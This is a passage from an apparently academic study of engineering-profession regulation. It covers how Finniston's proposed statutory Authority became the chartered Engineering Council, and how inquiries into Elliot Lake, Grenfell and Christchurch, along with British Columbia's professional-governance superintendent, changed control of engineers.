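He hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, but it took 15 months. The CEI sent him objections on 22 October. In November the government told Palmer that it would not seek approval for the charter until consultations had finished (Hansard, 1980). The Department of Industry circulated a revised draft in mid-January 1981 and another a week later.

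On 28 January the presidents of all 16 institutions in the CEI, together with its chairman, wrote to Joseph to express disquiet at how the discussions had developed. *The Structural Engineer* printed the opening of their letter on a page that its publisher catalogues as *Correspondence on natural frequencies of structure* (1981). In a passage that Palmer read to the Commons, they asked Joseph to recast the charter and warned that the current draft risked "unworkable relationships" between the new council and the institutions. Palmer took this as a threat not to cooperate. The threat had some force, because the CEI owned the Chartered Engineer title and the new body would need the CEI's register.

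The charter now had opponents on both sides. Labour MPs thought it too weak and tried to delete the clause that allowed the government to guarantee loans and pay grants to the new body, but they lost the vote by 152 to 108. Ward feared too much government control. He said the institutions worried that a future government could use the body to nationalise the profession. MacGregor assured the House that the government would have no power to direct the Council, which would work through the institutions as far as possible.

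By July 1981 Joseph had sent a draft charter to the Lord President. Sir Kenneth Corfield, an industrialist who had written a government report on product design, agreed to become the first chairman. The Crown granted the charter in November 1981, 22 months after Finniston reported.

### What the new Council kept and what it lost

Marshall described the draft charter to MPs on 30 July 1981, in Hansard (1981). The table compares its terms with Finniston's proposal.

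| | Finniston's Authority, 1980 | Engineering Council, draft charter of 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | Royal Charter |
| Members | 15 to 20, chosen by the Secretary of State | 15 to 24, appointed by the minister for three years and afterwards chosen by the Council under its byelaws |
| Place of industry | Half the balance of interests, and the chair | At least half the members with experience as employers or managers of engineers or technicians |
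| Money | Voted by Parliament, at least at first | Government help at first, then self-financing |
| Register | A national register with a new title in three grades | A national register in three sections, each with three stages |
| Accreditation of courses and training | Organised by the Authority itself | Controlled by the Council, with institutions as its agents wherever possible |
| Title | Registered Engineer | Chartered Engineer, for members of an approved institution or an affiliate |

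Several important elements of Finniston's proposals survived. The Council would still set a single national standard, and its members would sit as individuals, not as delegates of institutions. Its register went further than the committee had proposed by including technician engineers and technicians. Industry also kept the place Finniston had wanted for it.

The scheme no longer gave Parliament a role. Douglas complained that the January 1981 draft contained no duty to report to Parliament each year. MacGregor said only that he would consider adding one, or having copies of the annual report deposited in the Commons library.

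The rules on assessment and titles probably mattered more than the lack of a statute. An engineer could reach the top stage of the register without joining an institution, but would normally have to belong to one to use the title Chartered Engineer. The institutions therefore still controlled the qualification that employers recognised, and they did most of the assessment for the Council. The Council could set a demanding standard, but it would have struggled to replace a large institution that applied it leniently. The present system of licensed institutions resembles Joseph's arrangement.

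An act of parliament would not have guaranteed independence from the profession either, as Ontario's engineering act shows. Finniston's Authority was distinctive because a minister would appoint its members and its own staff would organise the assessments. A charter could have included both features, but the government provided for ministerial appointments only for the first three years and left out the Authority's role in organising assessment. This diluted Finniston's proposal, since the Council was weakest at checking that its standards were met.

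Finniston's recommendation 64, on engineering practice under the health and safety laws, also came to little. In 1987 a Labour MP, Terry Davis, asked what the government was doing about it. The minister replied, according to Hansard, that the Health and Safety Commission would decide in each case whether to adopt the first part of the recommendation or legislate for safe practice in some other way. The Commission normally consulted the Engineering Council on such rules, but the regulations would not necessarily require registered engineers.

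### What happened to the training proposals

The government handled degrees and training separately. Finniston wanted most engineering students to take a three-year Bachelor of Engineering (BEng) and the future leaders of the profession to take a four-year Master of Engineering (MEng). Both degrees would include more practical engineering than existing courses, and two years of structured training would follow.

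A national conference considered these ideas in October 1980. Mark Carlisle, the education secretary, gave the government's reply on 30 July 1981, the same day that Marshall described the draft charter. According to Hansard (1981), Carlisle had found strong support for more engineering practice in degrees but little for Finniston's precise split. The conference preferred a range of courses, most of them no longer than before, and treated the MEng as a one-year postgraduate course. Carlisle broadly agreed. He accepted that some further courses would need four years, but wanted to limit their number and offered no extra money. A university that lengthened a course would have to fund it from its existing budget, perhaps by admitting fewer students.

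Carlisle also endorsed the two years of training after graduation and said that industry would have to provide more places, but he promised neither a levy nor a legal duty on employers. The report addressed more recommendations to employers than to any other audience. Much of it therefore depended on voluntary action by companies that were then in a deep recession.

The MEng did eventually spread. In 1997 the Engineering Council tightened its rules so that new Chartered Engineers would normally need an accredited MEng, or a BEng followed by further study. Finniston had intended the longer degree for a minority of future leaders, but it became a normal route to the main professional title. The Council made this change 17 years after his report and had other reasons to raise its standards, so the report was only partly responsible. The episode fits Kingdon's idea that a proposal can go unadopted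 for years until conditions suit it.

### How the institutions regained control

The charter allowed the Council to choose its own members after the first three years, from names put forward by employers, educational institutions and the engineering institutions. The Engineering Council's *Our history* describes growing dissatisfaction among the engineering institutions with a governing body they considered unrepresentative, and concerns about overlapping responsibilities. A reform in 1995 made a Senate of 54 members, described as fully representative, the Council's governing body.

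The reform removed one of the main differences between the Council and the CEI. Palmer had said the CEI achieved little because its component bodies would not give it authority. Alan Williams, a former Labour industry minister, had warned in 1980 that an Authority representing every institution would become a talking shop. With 54 members, the Senate was more than twice the size of the largest council the 1981 draft allowed. The reform's defenders could answer that the Council depended on the institutions' cooperation and their members' registration fees, and could not lead people who felt excluded from it.

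Another review followed in 2001, of the breadth of the Council's work, and in 2002 the Council split in two. The Engineering Technology Board, now EngineeringUK, took on the promotion of engineering. The other body, now again called the Engineering Council, kept the register and answered largely to the institutions, which received most of the seats on its board. Finniston had wanted one body to do both jobs, because he thought that authority over qualifications would help it to influence employers and schools.

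These dates make the Council hard to judge by the ten-year test. Finniston's Authority failed at enactment, the second of the five stages. The chartered Council took over the setting of national standards from a federation of institutions in 1981. Its members were individuals, at least half of them with experience of employing or managing engineers. This arrangement was still in place ten years later, so it counts as lasting if the test is applied strictly. But it survived for only about 14 years, and the institutions did most of the checking throughout. A national register with common standards remains today, which is useful but much less than Finniston wanted.

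The Council later sought some legal backing. Its chief executive, Andrew Ramsay, gave evidence to a Commons committee's inquiry into engineering in the late 2000s. According to Building's *Engineering Council proposes protection of title*, he asked for statutory protection of the Council's three registered titles, and made clear that he was not asking the government to regulate engineers. He did not get that protection. More than a quarter of a million people held the titles then, more than were on the register at the end of 2025. The two figures come from different documents and may not count people in the same way, but they suggest that voluntary registration has declined.

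The profession has also gone on reviewing itself. The civil, mechanical and electrical engineering institutions asked John Uff, an engineer and barrister, to examine the profession. Like Finniston's report, his *UK Engineering 2016* (2017) covers the country's future need for engineers and technicians and the existing arrangements for supplying them. But because the institutions had commissioned the review, no minister had to respond to it, and any change to the institutions' own role needed their consent. The Engineering Council kept its charter.

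When the Council turned 40, it adopted a strategy to 2025 that aimed to change how people see registration. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, one of the institutions in the system, describes this in *Engineering Council marks 40 years of regulating the UK engineering profession* as a move from a benefit to the registrant to an "expectation of the individual". Finniston had hoped in 1980 that employers would come to expect registration, and four decades later the Council was still trying to persuade them. The law has since begun to create that expectation in some kinds of building work, but only after a fatal fire.

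### Why the Authority never became law

Lobbying by the institutions is the most obvious explanation. Joseph met their leaders in July 1980 and a month later adopted the legal form they preferred, along with the delegation of accreditation. Palmer said they had cast a spell on Joseph. The institutions were well organised, already ran the system and could refuse to hand over the title, as Olson's theory would predict for a profession facing reform.

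But the institutions did not get everything they wanted. All 16 presidents rejected the draft of January 1981, and Joseph went ahead with a charter that still let him make the first appointments and required a strong presence from industry. Palmer, who had no reason to flatter the government, thought the January draft was considerably better than the first, and credited criticism from industry, employers and trade unions. The institutions' influence therefore explains the choice of a charter and the delegation of assessment better than it explains the Council's original membership. They gained control of the membership later, through the changes of 1995 and 2002.

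The change of government mattered too. Joseph wanted a smaller state, and journalists had already called the proposed Authority a "quango", a public body at arm's length from ministers. Labour MPs, whose party had commissioned the inquiry, supported a statute and voted against the government's clause. Yet several Conservatives, including Hampson and Waldegrave, spoke for a strong Authority, and both front benches said the issue was not a party one. Labour also did not revive the proposal when it governed from 1997 to 2010, although in those years the Council split in two and Ramsay asked for protection of titles. A Labour victory in 1979 might have produced a statute while Varley was still interested, but it would not have guaranteed one.

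Accounts that put more weight on employers disagree about whether the CBI backed the Authority. The parliamentary debates of the time largely settle the question. In June 1980 Huckfield said that the CBI, the Engineering Employers' Federation and the Trades Union Congress attached great importance to the idea of an engineering authority, and Palmer said that all three supported "the essential Finniston". Both men wanted the Authority and neither quoted the CBI's submission, but no minister corrected them. By early 1981 MacGregor told the House that the CBI and the Federation supported the draft charter. John Cunningham, Labour's spokesman, did not deny this and said only that their support was recent.

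The CBI supported a new national body in 1980 and accepted the chartered version in 1981. The debates contain no sign that it insisted on a statute. This probably satisfied Joseph, who needed employers to cooperate with the new body and could drop the Authority without losing their support. Waldegrave, a liaison officer for the Engineering Employers' Federation in the west of England, reported that the Federation wanted a small body with at least half its members from industry, and preferred the word "council" to "authority". The government's charter met the last two wishes, but allowed the Council up to 24 members. Waldegrave also said that the largest firms took a detached view because they trained most of their own engineers and could look after themselves.

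It is harder to show that employers feared licensing. Waldegrave expected them to oppose any rule that stopped them from hiring an unconventional genius, and he warned against another closed shop. But Finniston had not proposed a general licence, so any such fear must have been about what a statutory register might lead to. Supporters of the Authority gave some grounds for it, since Huckfield spoke of registration "leading to licensing" and Hampson thought that the Authority needed stronger powers. These speeches may have made a voluntary register look dangerous to firms that would otherwise have accepted it, but I know of no employer who gave this as a reason for opposing the report.

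Divisions within the profession helped the government choose a middle course. The Institution of Electrical Engineers supported the essentials of the Authority, the CEI wanted to keep its functions in the profession's hands, and the engineers' unions criticised the first draft of the charter. Leaders and members may also have disagreed. Ward cited polls in which many of the institutions' 200,000 members opposed the charter, and MacGregor claimed that quite a lot of engineers did not share their leaders' views, but neither said how many. A united profession could have bargained for a strong Authority on its own terms or blocked any new body. Its leaders did not unite until January 1981, after Joseph had ruled out a statute and while he was negotiating over details.

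In *Governing under Pressure* (1979), the political scientists Grant Jordan and Jeremy Richardson argued that British departments prefer to negotiate policy with the groups it affects rather than impose it on them. They then followed the engineers' case from the report to the charter, first in an interim study, Richardson (1983), in *Policy-making and engineering change*, and then in a 1984 article, *Engineering a Consensus*. Jordan later wrote a book on the case, *Engineers and Professional Self-Regulation* (1992).

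Their general argument fits the events of 1980 and 1981 well. The department consulted some 370 bodies, circulated one draft after another and invited suggestions for the Council's members, receiving 280. MacGregor defended the charter mainly by arguing that ministers had to carry as much opinion with them as possible. Under that approach, a proposal is likely to lose its strongest provisions if an essential group firmly opposes it, whatever its merits. The institutions were essential because they had the assessors, the records and the title, and a minister who wanted a working register within a year or two could not easily do without them.

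Negotiation is only part of the explanation. Most respondents had supported a new national body, and a minister who wanted a statute could have used that majority against the institutions. Palmer urged Joseph to do so if they refused to cooperate. Joseph preferred a body independent of government, and the consultation gave him respectable reasons to create one. The most convincing explanation combines his preference with the institutions' hold on the existing system and the employers' willingness to accept a charter. That hold also helps to explain the later changes. Joseph left the institutions intact, with their members, income and assessors, and the Council needed all three. Patashnik's account of reforms that fail to break up the old arrangements describes what followed better than any theory about the report's reception.

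## Do deaths from building failures bring firmer control of engineers?

No deaths prompted the Finniston report, which may be one reason ministers felt free to drop the Authority it proposed. Inquiries into fatal building failures in Ontario, England and New Zealand can help test the common belief that professions lose control of their own affairs only after a disaster, when the public demands it. Each inquiry led to calls for firmer control of engineers, and each produced some change. But the rules for engineers came years after the recommendations or have still not arrived, and governments acted faster on the buildings than on the people who design them.

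### The Elliot Lake inquiry

In June 2012 part of the rooftop car park at the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, northern Ontario, fell into the mall below. The collapse killed Lucie Aylwin and Doloris Perizzolo and injured several other people. Water and salt had been getting into the structure for years, and an engineer who inspected it that spring had reported that it was sound. The next month the provincial government set up a commission of inquiry under Judge Paul Bélanger, who reported on 15 October 2014.

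The engineers' regulator, Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), had proposed many of the recommendations. It had a formal right to take part in the hearings on events before the collapse, and it submitted 11 proposals. On the day the report came out, Professional Engineers Ontario (2014) announced that Bélanger had endorsed almost all of them. He agreed that PEO should certify specialists in structural engineering, who would prepare and seal reports on the safety of existing buildings. He also wanted a standard for inspecting such buildings and more public information about engineers the regulator had disciplined.

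Recommendation 1.24 asked PEO to set up mandatory continuing professional education "as soon as possible" and no later than April 2016, 18 months after the report. PEO welcomed the recommendation and already had a task force working on the subject, but the mandatory programme did not begin until 1 January 2023, more than eight years after the report.

### Why the training rule took eight years

Professional Engineers Ontario's council had created the task force in March 2014, before Bélanger reported. The Ontario Society of Professional Engineers (OSPE), which speaks for engineers but does not regulate them, had proposed a version of Alberta's programme. The task force recorded in its report that the council had set up at least three earlier groups and had abandoned every attempt to bring in a programme "in the face of opposition". By then every other provincial and territorial engineering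 regulator except British Columbia's required its practising members to do continuing professional development (CPD).

The task force did not want to copy the other programmes, which required 240 hours over three years. In most of them, an engineer could claim up to 50 hours a year for ordinary engineering work and another 20 a year for community activities and volunteering, and so collect 210 of the 240 hours without studying anything. The task force proposed that engineers should instead assess the risk their work posed to the public, with more training for riskier work and less for engineers whose firms had good systems for checking designs. Bélanger wanted engineers to gain greater expertise, but the task force aimed only to keep them at a safe level.

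There were good arguments for this design, but it took time. The task force recommended a second task force to work out the details. That group's report, Professional Engineers Ontario's *Final Report* (2016), is dated 18 November 2016, seven months after Bélanger's deadline.

On 25 September 2015, a few weeks before the first task force finished its work, the council passed a motion affirming its intent to put any mandatory requirement to a referendum of members (Professional Engineers Ontario, 2019). The motion gave the engineers who would have to follow the rule a veto over a safety recommendation made after two deaths.

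The council never held the referendum, so nobody knows how licence holders would have voted. In a poll for the task force, over 80% of respondents supported a programme based on its principles. But only 8.8% of licence holders took part, and people who answer a survey about training may like it more than those who don't. Only 15 licence holders had used PEO's existing voluntary scheme for reporting CPD, which suggests weaker support than the poll found.

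Engineers elect most of the regulator's council, so opponents of the rule could run for seats on it. Imani (2020), a council candidate, told voters that a mandatory programme would make them pay for "needless courses" just to keep their licences. Another candidate, Thomas Chong, wanted members to have the final say in a referendum, according to the candidates' statements that OSPE published. Spink (2021) campaigned for the rule and reminded voters that it was more than four years late. In response to the complaint about cost, she said that engineers could choose their own activities, including teaching and reading technical journals. Olson's account of small and large groups fits the contest well, because engineers would bear the cost of the rule and could vote on who made it, while the people who use the buildings had no vote.

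The regulator settled for a voluntary programme, Practice Evaluation and Knowledge (PEAK), in March 2017. Its registrar, Gerard McDonald, told the trade magazine Design Engineering that PEO was wary of a mandatory scheme because earlier attempts had failed. The only pressure on engineers was that the online directory would show who had completed each part. By March 2020 compliance was 15% (Perruzza, 2020, *OSPE’s CEO Reflects on Elliot Lake Report Anniversary*). As chief executive of OSPE, which offers professional development to engineers, Perruzza had an interest in a mandatory rule, but the figure came from the PEO registrar's report.

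Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) had one reasonable excuse for the delay. It had warned in 2014 that its authority was limited and that it would need help from the provincial government. The legislature provided that help in Bill 177, which it passed on 14 December 2017 with support from all three parties. According to PEO's *GLP Notes 17.0* (2018), the amendments reflected the regulator's own requests. They required PEO to publish disciplinary information about engineers but only allowed it to create a CPD programme, and its council did not use that power for more than three years.

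Two further reviews seem to have changed PEO's mind. In April 2019 the jury at an inquest into the death of Scott Johnson, a drum technician killed when a concert stage collapsed in Toronto in 2012, also called for mandatory CPD. A review that PEO had commissioned from Harry Cayton followed a month later, using guidelines from Britain's Professional Standards Authority, the oversight regulator for health and care. The Voice (2021), OSPE's magazine, lists both reviews and Bélanger's report as having recommended mandatory CPD. On 26 February 2021 the council voted for a mandatory programme and, according to OSPE's *Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO) to Move Forward with Mandatory Continuing Professional Development* (2021), withdrew the promise of a referendum. The provincial cabinet approved the regulation in 2022.

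Over the eight years, getting the legal power took three years and two months, the council took another three years and two months to decide to use it, and writing the regulation and bringing it into force took almost two years. The council's reluctance therefore delayed the regulation about as long as the missing law did, and perhaps longer, because the legislature might have acted sooner if the regulator had presented a finished programme. The mall collapse led to the recommendation, but the council's vote followed a second inquiry into a death and a critical report on the regulator itself.

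*O. Reg. 353/22* (Government of Ontario, 2022) allows the registrar to suspend an engineer's licence until the engineer complies. Professional Engineers Ontario chose not to enforce the rule in its first year but promised enforcement from 2024, with suspensions and audits to follow "eventually".

Even if the rule survives until 2033, it will not count as a lasting reform, because the profession wrote it and enforces it itself.

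### What remains open in Ontario

The public can now see disciplinary records, and engineers must do continuing professional development. The more demanding proposals on structural engineers have made less progress. A year after the report, the provincial government listed five areas of progress, and only one concerned engineering. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Ontario reports some progress on Elliot Lake recommendations* (2015) describes that one as a panel to advise on the safety of existing buildings, including which should have mandatory inspections. The other four concerned emergency response, after a chaotic rescue at the mall.

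Chris Roney had spoken for the committee that prepared PEO's evidence to the inquiry. In October 2020 he commented under Perruzza's article that the council had decided not to implement most of PEO's own proposals, including the designation for structural specialists. Another member of the committee agreed that the council had failed to act on several of them. Both were frustrated with their former colleagues, but they knew what PEO had told the inquiry. Roney also counted mandatory CPD among PEO's proposals, whereas the 2014 press release presents it as Bélanger's addition.

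It is easier to see why the specialist designation stalled than why the CPD rule did. Every engineer can satisfy a CPD rule by doing some training, but a specialist register would stop most licensed engineers from signing certain reports, including some who had done that work for years, so it would heavily burden an identifiable group.

### From Grenfell Tower to the Building Safety Act

The fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people in June 2017. The government set up a public inquiry and also commissioned a quicker review of building regulations from Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Her final report, published in May 2018, recommended a new regulator for tall residential buildings, specific people named as responsible for safety at each stage, and "gateways" at which the regulator could stop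 a project.

Parliament enacted much of this in the Building Safety Act 2022, which *The Building Safety Regime* (Marler, 2026) connects to both the Hackitt review and the Grenfell inquiry. The act created the Building Safety Regulator within the HSE. Its regime covers residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys, which goes further than Hackitt's suggestion of starting at ten storeys. The main duties on new projects took effect in October 2023, about five years and five months after her report.

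She was more cautious about the professions. Instead of recommending a licence for engineers, she gave the industry a year to propose a body that would oversee competence. The act requires designers and contractors to be competent, and a committee of industry representatives advises on what competence means. In May 2026 the committee published 15 principles for managing competence, according to Tresham (2026), a construction lawyer. The law does not require a building's designers to be on the Engineering Council's register, so the engineering institutions still decide what a good engineer is, much as they did after Finniston.

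Building inspectors are the exception. Since 2024, people who check building work in England have had to register with the new regulator, which sets their code of conduct and can strike them off. A public body took over responsibility for the competence and conduct of a whole occupation within six years of the review. Inspectors probably had less power to resist than engineers, because their job is to enforce the state's rules and many work for local councils. The change is still provisional, but it is the clearest transfer of control in any of these cases.

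The regulator has struggled to keep up with its work. Marler reports that by July 2026 it had assessed only 2,000 of about 15,000 existing high-rise buildings, and 66% of those assessed had failed. It has since decided to concentrate on a smaller number of the most dangerous buildings. The government has also consulted on a lighter regime for simple, high-volume work and for routine telecommunications jobs. These changes may be sensible, because a regulator that checks everything slowly protects few people, but they also suggest that pressure to relax the rules began within three years of their taking effect.

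### What the Grenfell inquiry asked of the professions

The Grenfell inquiry made 58 recommendations in its second and final report, published in September 2024. According to Edwin Coe's *The Government's Annual Report 2026* (2026), the government accepted 49 in full and nine in principle. The government tracks these alongside three left over from the inquiry's first report, making 61.

The official count of closed recommendations has risen quickly, from 12 in February 2026 (UK government, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On*, 2026) to 21 in May (UK government, *Progress report May 2026*, 2026) and 30 by 10 September (UK government, *Progress report September 2026*, 2026). In February, ministers expected to close 70% by the end of the year, which would mean closing about a dozen more in under four months. They expect to finish by the end of 2029.

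Construction has moved more slowly than fire services and emergency planning. Only nine of its 28 recommendations were complete in September, one more than in May, and none of the nine has put a profession under new control. The nine include moving fire safety into one department, adding academics to advisory committees and taking advice on lift keys. Two more were for a panel to consider how England organises building control, and these counted as complete once the panel had reported.

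In the construction part of the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), ministers also set out what would make each recommendation "complete", and several of these tests ask for less than the inquiry did:

- The inquiry wanted a law requiring a senior manager at the lead designer's firm to sign a statement that the design is safe. The government will mark this complete once it has consulted on the idea and explained it to the construction and insurance industries.
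- It wanted main contractors on higher-risk buildings to need a licence. The government's test is a finished review and "a plan to introduce licensing".
- It wanted a law making gas companies check certain safety valves at least every three years. The government has already marked this complete, although its test was that it had made people more aware of the valves.

The government could therefore report all 61 as complete in 2029 while main contractors still worked without licences. It may do more than its tests require, and it argued that a fixed three-year interval for the valves would not suit every site.

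Architects get the most lenient treatment. The inquiry itself left the judgement to the profession, asking the architects' regulator and professional institute to check whether their own improvements to training were sufficient. The government will mark this complete when the institute finishes its review and confirms that the improvements are sufficient.

### Fire engineers, fire risk assessors and the single regulator

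Fire engineers work out how a building should resist fire and how people will escape. Anyone in England can call themselves a fire engineer. The inquiry recommended that the law protect the profession and that an independent body register its members and regulate their conduct. This is the closest of its proposals to Finniston's Authority, though it covers only one branch of engineering.

Ministers accepted it in full and convened a panel of experts, which met 11 times during 2025. In December the UK government published its plan, *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (2025). Under the plan, only registered people could call themselves fire engineers or carry out certain work, above all writing a building's fire safety strategy. This would be a licence to practise, which British governments have rarely required of any kind of engineer.

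Ministers have not decided who would run the plan. They may enlarge an existing regulator or professional body, or create the new independent one that the inquiry recommended. This choice will determine how much of the proposal survives. If an engineering institution became the regulator, it would control a legal barrier to entering its own members' profession, which could leave the profession with more power than it has now. The board advising on the transition includes the Engineering Council, the Institution of Fire Engineers, and the architects' and building safety regulators, which have useful experience but also a stake in the decision.

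The plan also needs primary legislation, and the government promised to consult on the details in 2026. Its September report records the new board and £13 million for university places, but no consultation. The report also corrects the government's earlier statement that developers must already submit a fire safety strategy when they apply to build a higher-risk building, which the law does not require. The rule that a registered fire engineer must write the strategy cannot take effect until fire engineers are registered.

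The government is a little further along in regulating fire risk assessors, who inspect occupied buildings. It has promised to make independent certification of their competence compulsory, consulted on this between March and June 2026, and planned to publish its response by the end of the year. Certification bodies approved by the national accreditation service would do the checking, but compulsory certification also needs an act of Parliament.

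The inquiry's first recommendation was that one construction regulator take over functions now divided among several. NFRC (2026), the roofing contractors' trade body, reports that the government agreed to ten of the twelve functions proposed. The government refused to let the regulator test and certify construction products or issue certificates of compliance, because certifying products that it also policed would be a conflict of interest. This change may improve on the inquiry's design.

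In January 2026 ministers moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the HSE to become the basis of the new body, but this gave it no new powers (Thomson Snell & Passmore, *Building Safety Act 2022*, 2026). The full regulator needs another act, and Tresham does not expect implementation to begin before 2028. A wider strategy for building professions is due in spring 2027. According to the Institution of Fire Engineers' *A single construction regulator*, it will consider whether the state should regulate more of these professions and reserve some tasks for qualified people.

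All these promises depend on finding time in Parliament. The building safety bill that the government introduced in October 2026 is about removing unsafe cladding. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Major milestone reached in ending building safety crisis* (2026) describes duties on building owners, larger penalties and easier claims against cladding manufacturers, but no measure to register engineers. The next general election must take place by August 2029, a few months before ministers expect to finish, so a different government may have to keep the last of the promises.

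### New Zealand after the Canterbury earthquakes

The Christchurch earthquake of February 2011 killed 185 people in New Zealand, 115 of them in one office block, the Canterbury Television building. A royal commission, which completed its report in late 2012, found serious faults in the building's design.

A 2002 act protected the title Chartered Professional Engineer in New Zealand, but most engineering work did not require it. The commission wanted stricter requirements for complex buildings, including that a specially recognised structural engineer certify the design before construction. It also thought engineers needed a clearer duty to tell the authorities about dangerous buildings.

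The first of these changes was a revised code of ethics, in force from July 2016, which obliges chartered engineers to report certain dangers they discover. The profession could make this change largely by amending its own rules, but restricting who may do the work required legislation, on which the government consulted repeatedly. In 2022 ministers agreed on a broader scheme under which all professional engineers would register and those in high-risk fields would need a licence. They had not passed it into law when they lost office in October 2023, almost 11 years after the commission finished.

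### What the delays have in common

The table gives the time from each report to the first binding rule on professionals, and the main proposal that was still missing or weaker than recommended.

| Report | First binding rule | Time taken | Missing or weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canterbury, late 2012 | Duty to report dangers, July 2016 | About 3½ years | Certification of complex designs by a specially recognised engineer |
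| Elliot Lake, October 2014 | Mandatory CPD, January 2023 | 8 years 2 months | Structural specialists; the aim of greater expertise |
| Hackitt, May 2018 | Competence duties on designers and contractors, October 2023 | 5 years 5 months | Little, though she asked for no licence |
| Grenfell, September 2024 | None on engineers by autumn 2026 | Over 2 years so far | Independence of the fire engineers' regulator still undecided |

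Disasters do not reliably make reform faster. Finniston's report led to a chartered Council in 22 months without any deaths to add urgency, although a charter that most of the interested parties could accept was much easier to arrange than an act. Speed also depended on who had to agree. New Zealand's engineers could change their code fairly quickly, whereas Ontario's engineers could have had mandatory training years earlier if their elected council had wanted it.

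In England, at least, the deaths did lead to a powerful regulator of buildings. People living in unsafe flats know they are affected, can organise and want the work done now. By the end of July 2026 the government was monitoring 4,697 buildings with unsafe cladding, and owners had finished repairs on 1,833 of them. Fewer people campaign for a register of fire engineers, whose benefits would come slowly and to residents who could not tell that a competent engineer had protected them. A scandal can mobilise people, as Wilson argued, but they press hardest for what affects them directly. Ministers could also defend putting cladding first, because removing it protects residents sooner than changing how engineers qualify.

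These cases probably overstate the effect of deaths, since all of them had a formal inquiry with time and staff to study the profession. One reader of Perruzza's article recalled an earlier mall roof collapse in Sarnia, Ontario, that killed one person after similar leaks. If the reader is right, that collapse came about ten years before Elliot Lake and did not lead Ontario to require regular inspections of such buildings.

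## Does a permanent supervisor over the professions keep reform alive?

Ontario's engineers could put off mandatory training for years partly because nobody outside their council could order it to act. In 2018 British Columbia gave that power to a permanent superintendent, who oversees the bodies that regulate engineers, foresters and several other professions. A superintendent can keep asking what happened to a reform after an inquiry has closed and ministers have changed jobs, as long as the government keeps the office strong enough to do so.

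### The Haddock review

In the early 2000s British Columbia cut its technical staff and adopted a system called professional reliance. The government set the result it wanted for a forest or a river, the company planning the work hired professionals to decide how to achieve it, and officials checked afterwards. Casey's advice on professional bodies contributed to a wider review of this system by Mark Haddock, an environmental lawyer. The government announced the review in October 2017, after a mine-waste dam failed at Mount Polley and pollution reached an aquifer at Hullcar (Haddock 2018, *Professional Reliance Review*). The ombudsperson, the auditor general and the province's forestry watchdog had also each found gaps in the system.

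The engineers' regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, disciplined three engineers over Mount Polley. Two resigned and the third received a two-month suspension, according to *Professional Governance Act Transition Overview* (Lutes, 2023). Lutes, a lawyer, wrote the memorandum for the province's planners, who were considering whether to join the new scheme.

Haddock's team checked whether five professional regulators were obeying their own laws and examined 36 types of government decision that relied on professionals. Four ministries administered the five regulators' acts, and none had much expertise in governing a profession. Haddock first recommended an independent office with 12 functions, including investigating regulators, giving them orders and, if necessary, replacing their councils. His second recommendation was a single law with ten common elements, including a duty to train,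 a power to regulate firms and protection for whistleblowers.

The other 119 recommendations concerned the government's own work. Thirty-two were general, such as restoring officials' authority to question professionals' reports and hiring enough staff to read them. The remaining 87 applied to particular regimes, from mushroom composting to dam safety. Haddock warned that better governance of the professions would have limited effect without these changes.

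In *Professional Foresters respond to government review on professional reliance*, Gelowitz (2018), chief executive of the foresters' regulator, called the first two "unnecessarily heavy-handed". She pointed out that the audits had found that all five regulators complied with their legislation, and she doubted that a new office would improve any forest. But Haddock's complaint was about the legislation itself, so showing that the regulators complied with it does not answer the complaint. Gelowitz's other objection, that professionals would pay for the changes through their fees, proved correct. Lutes reports that most of the regulators later raised fees, some substantially.

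Ministers went ahead anyway. Haddock's report came out on 28 June 2018. The environment minister introduced a bill on 22 October, according to AIBC's *Bill 49–2018* (2018), a notice from the architects' regulator, and it became law on 27 November. Kingdon's account of coinciding streams fits these five months well. The governing party had promised the review in its 2017 agreement with the Greens, whose support it needed, and Haddock had modelled much of his proposed office on the province's existing health law, so the drafters had something to copy. Cost probably mattered too, because professionals would pay for most of the two governance recommendations, while many of the other 119 would have required more public staff or tighter rules for logging, mining and farming.

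### What the superintendent can do and has done

British Columbia's *Professional Governance Act* (2018) makes the superintendent responsible for how regulators work in general, but does not let the superintendent take over an ordinary complaint against one engineer. The table lists the superintendent's main powers.

| Power | Limit | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| Review a regulator's new bylaws before they take effect | The government can disallow a bylaw | Five sets of changes in 2025 |
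| Give a regulator's board a binding directive | The superintendent must publish it | One in February 2022; none described in the two latest annual reports |
| Audit or investigate a regulator and compel witnesses | Individual practitioners' cases only if the matter is systemic or on a short list | None described in the two latest annual reports |
| Replace a board with a public administrator | Cabinet can reverse the appointment within 45 days | None described in the two latest annual reports |
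| Recommend that another profession join the scheme | The minister and cabinet decide | Landscape architects, recommended in 2022 and still preparing to join in 2026 |
| Fine people who break the act | Cabinet must first make regulations | No regulations by October 2023 |

The act left professionals in the majority on each regulator's board. Registrants elect seven members from candidates a nomination committee has screened, and the government appoints four from outside the profession. Haddock had suggested that outsiders might hold up to half the seats. But the act limits what registrants can block. It requires every board to set up continuing education, which engineers in Ontario were still resisting, and amendments in 2022 removed the sections that had allowed registrants to hold referenda.

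In its first full year, the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance reviewed all five regulators against 20 standards, according to its *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022). It gathered written evidence, held interviews and wrote to each regulator about where it could improve. The directive of February 2022 required regulators to publish descriptions of the work that the law reserves for their members. The engineers' regulator began to license firms, including some ministries and public corporations, as well as individuals. A solicitor whose letter appeared to threaten a reprisal, which the act forbids, agreed to withdraw the wording after learning of the rule.

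The Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance planned to follow these first reviews with a yearly check on a few standards at a time. Its *Professional Governance Act Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) describes a first review of the architects, who had joined in 2023, but no further review of the original five. Its *Professional Governance Act Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists no reviews. Most of the work described in the two reports concerns bylaws, board appointments, advice and applications from other professions.

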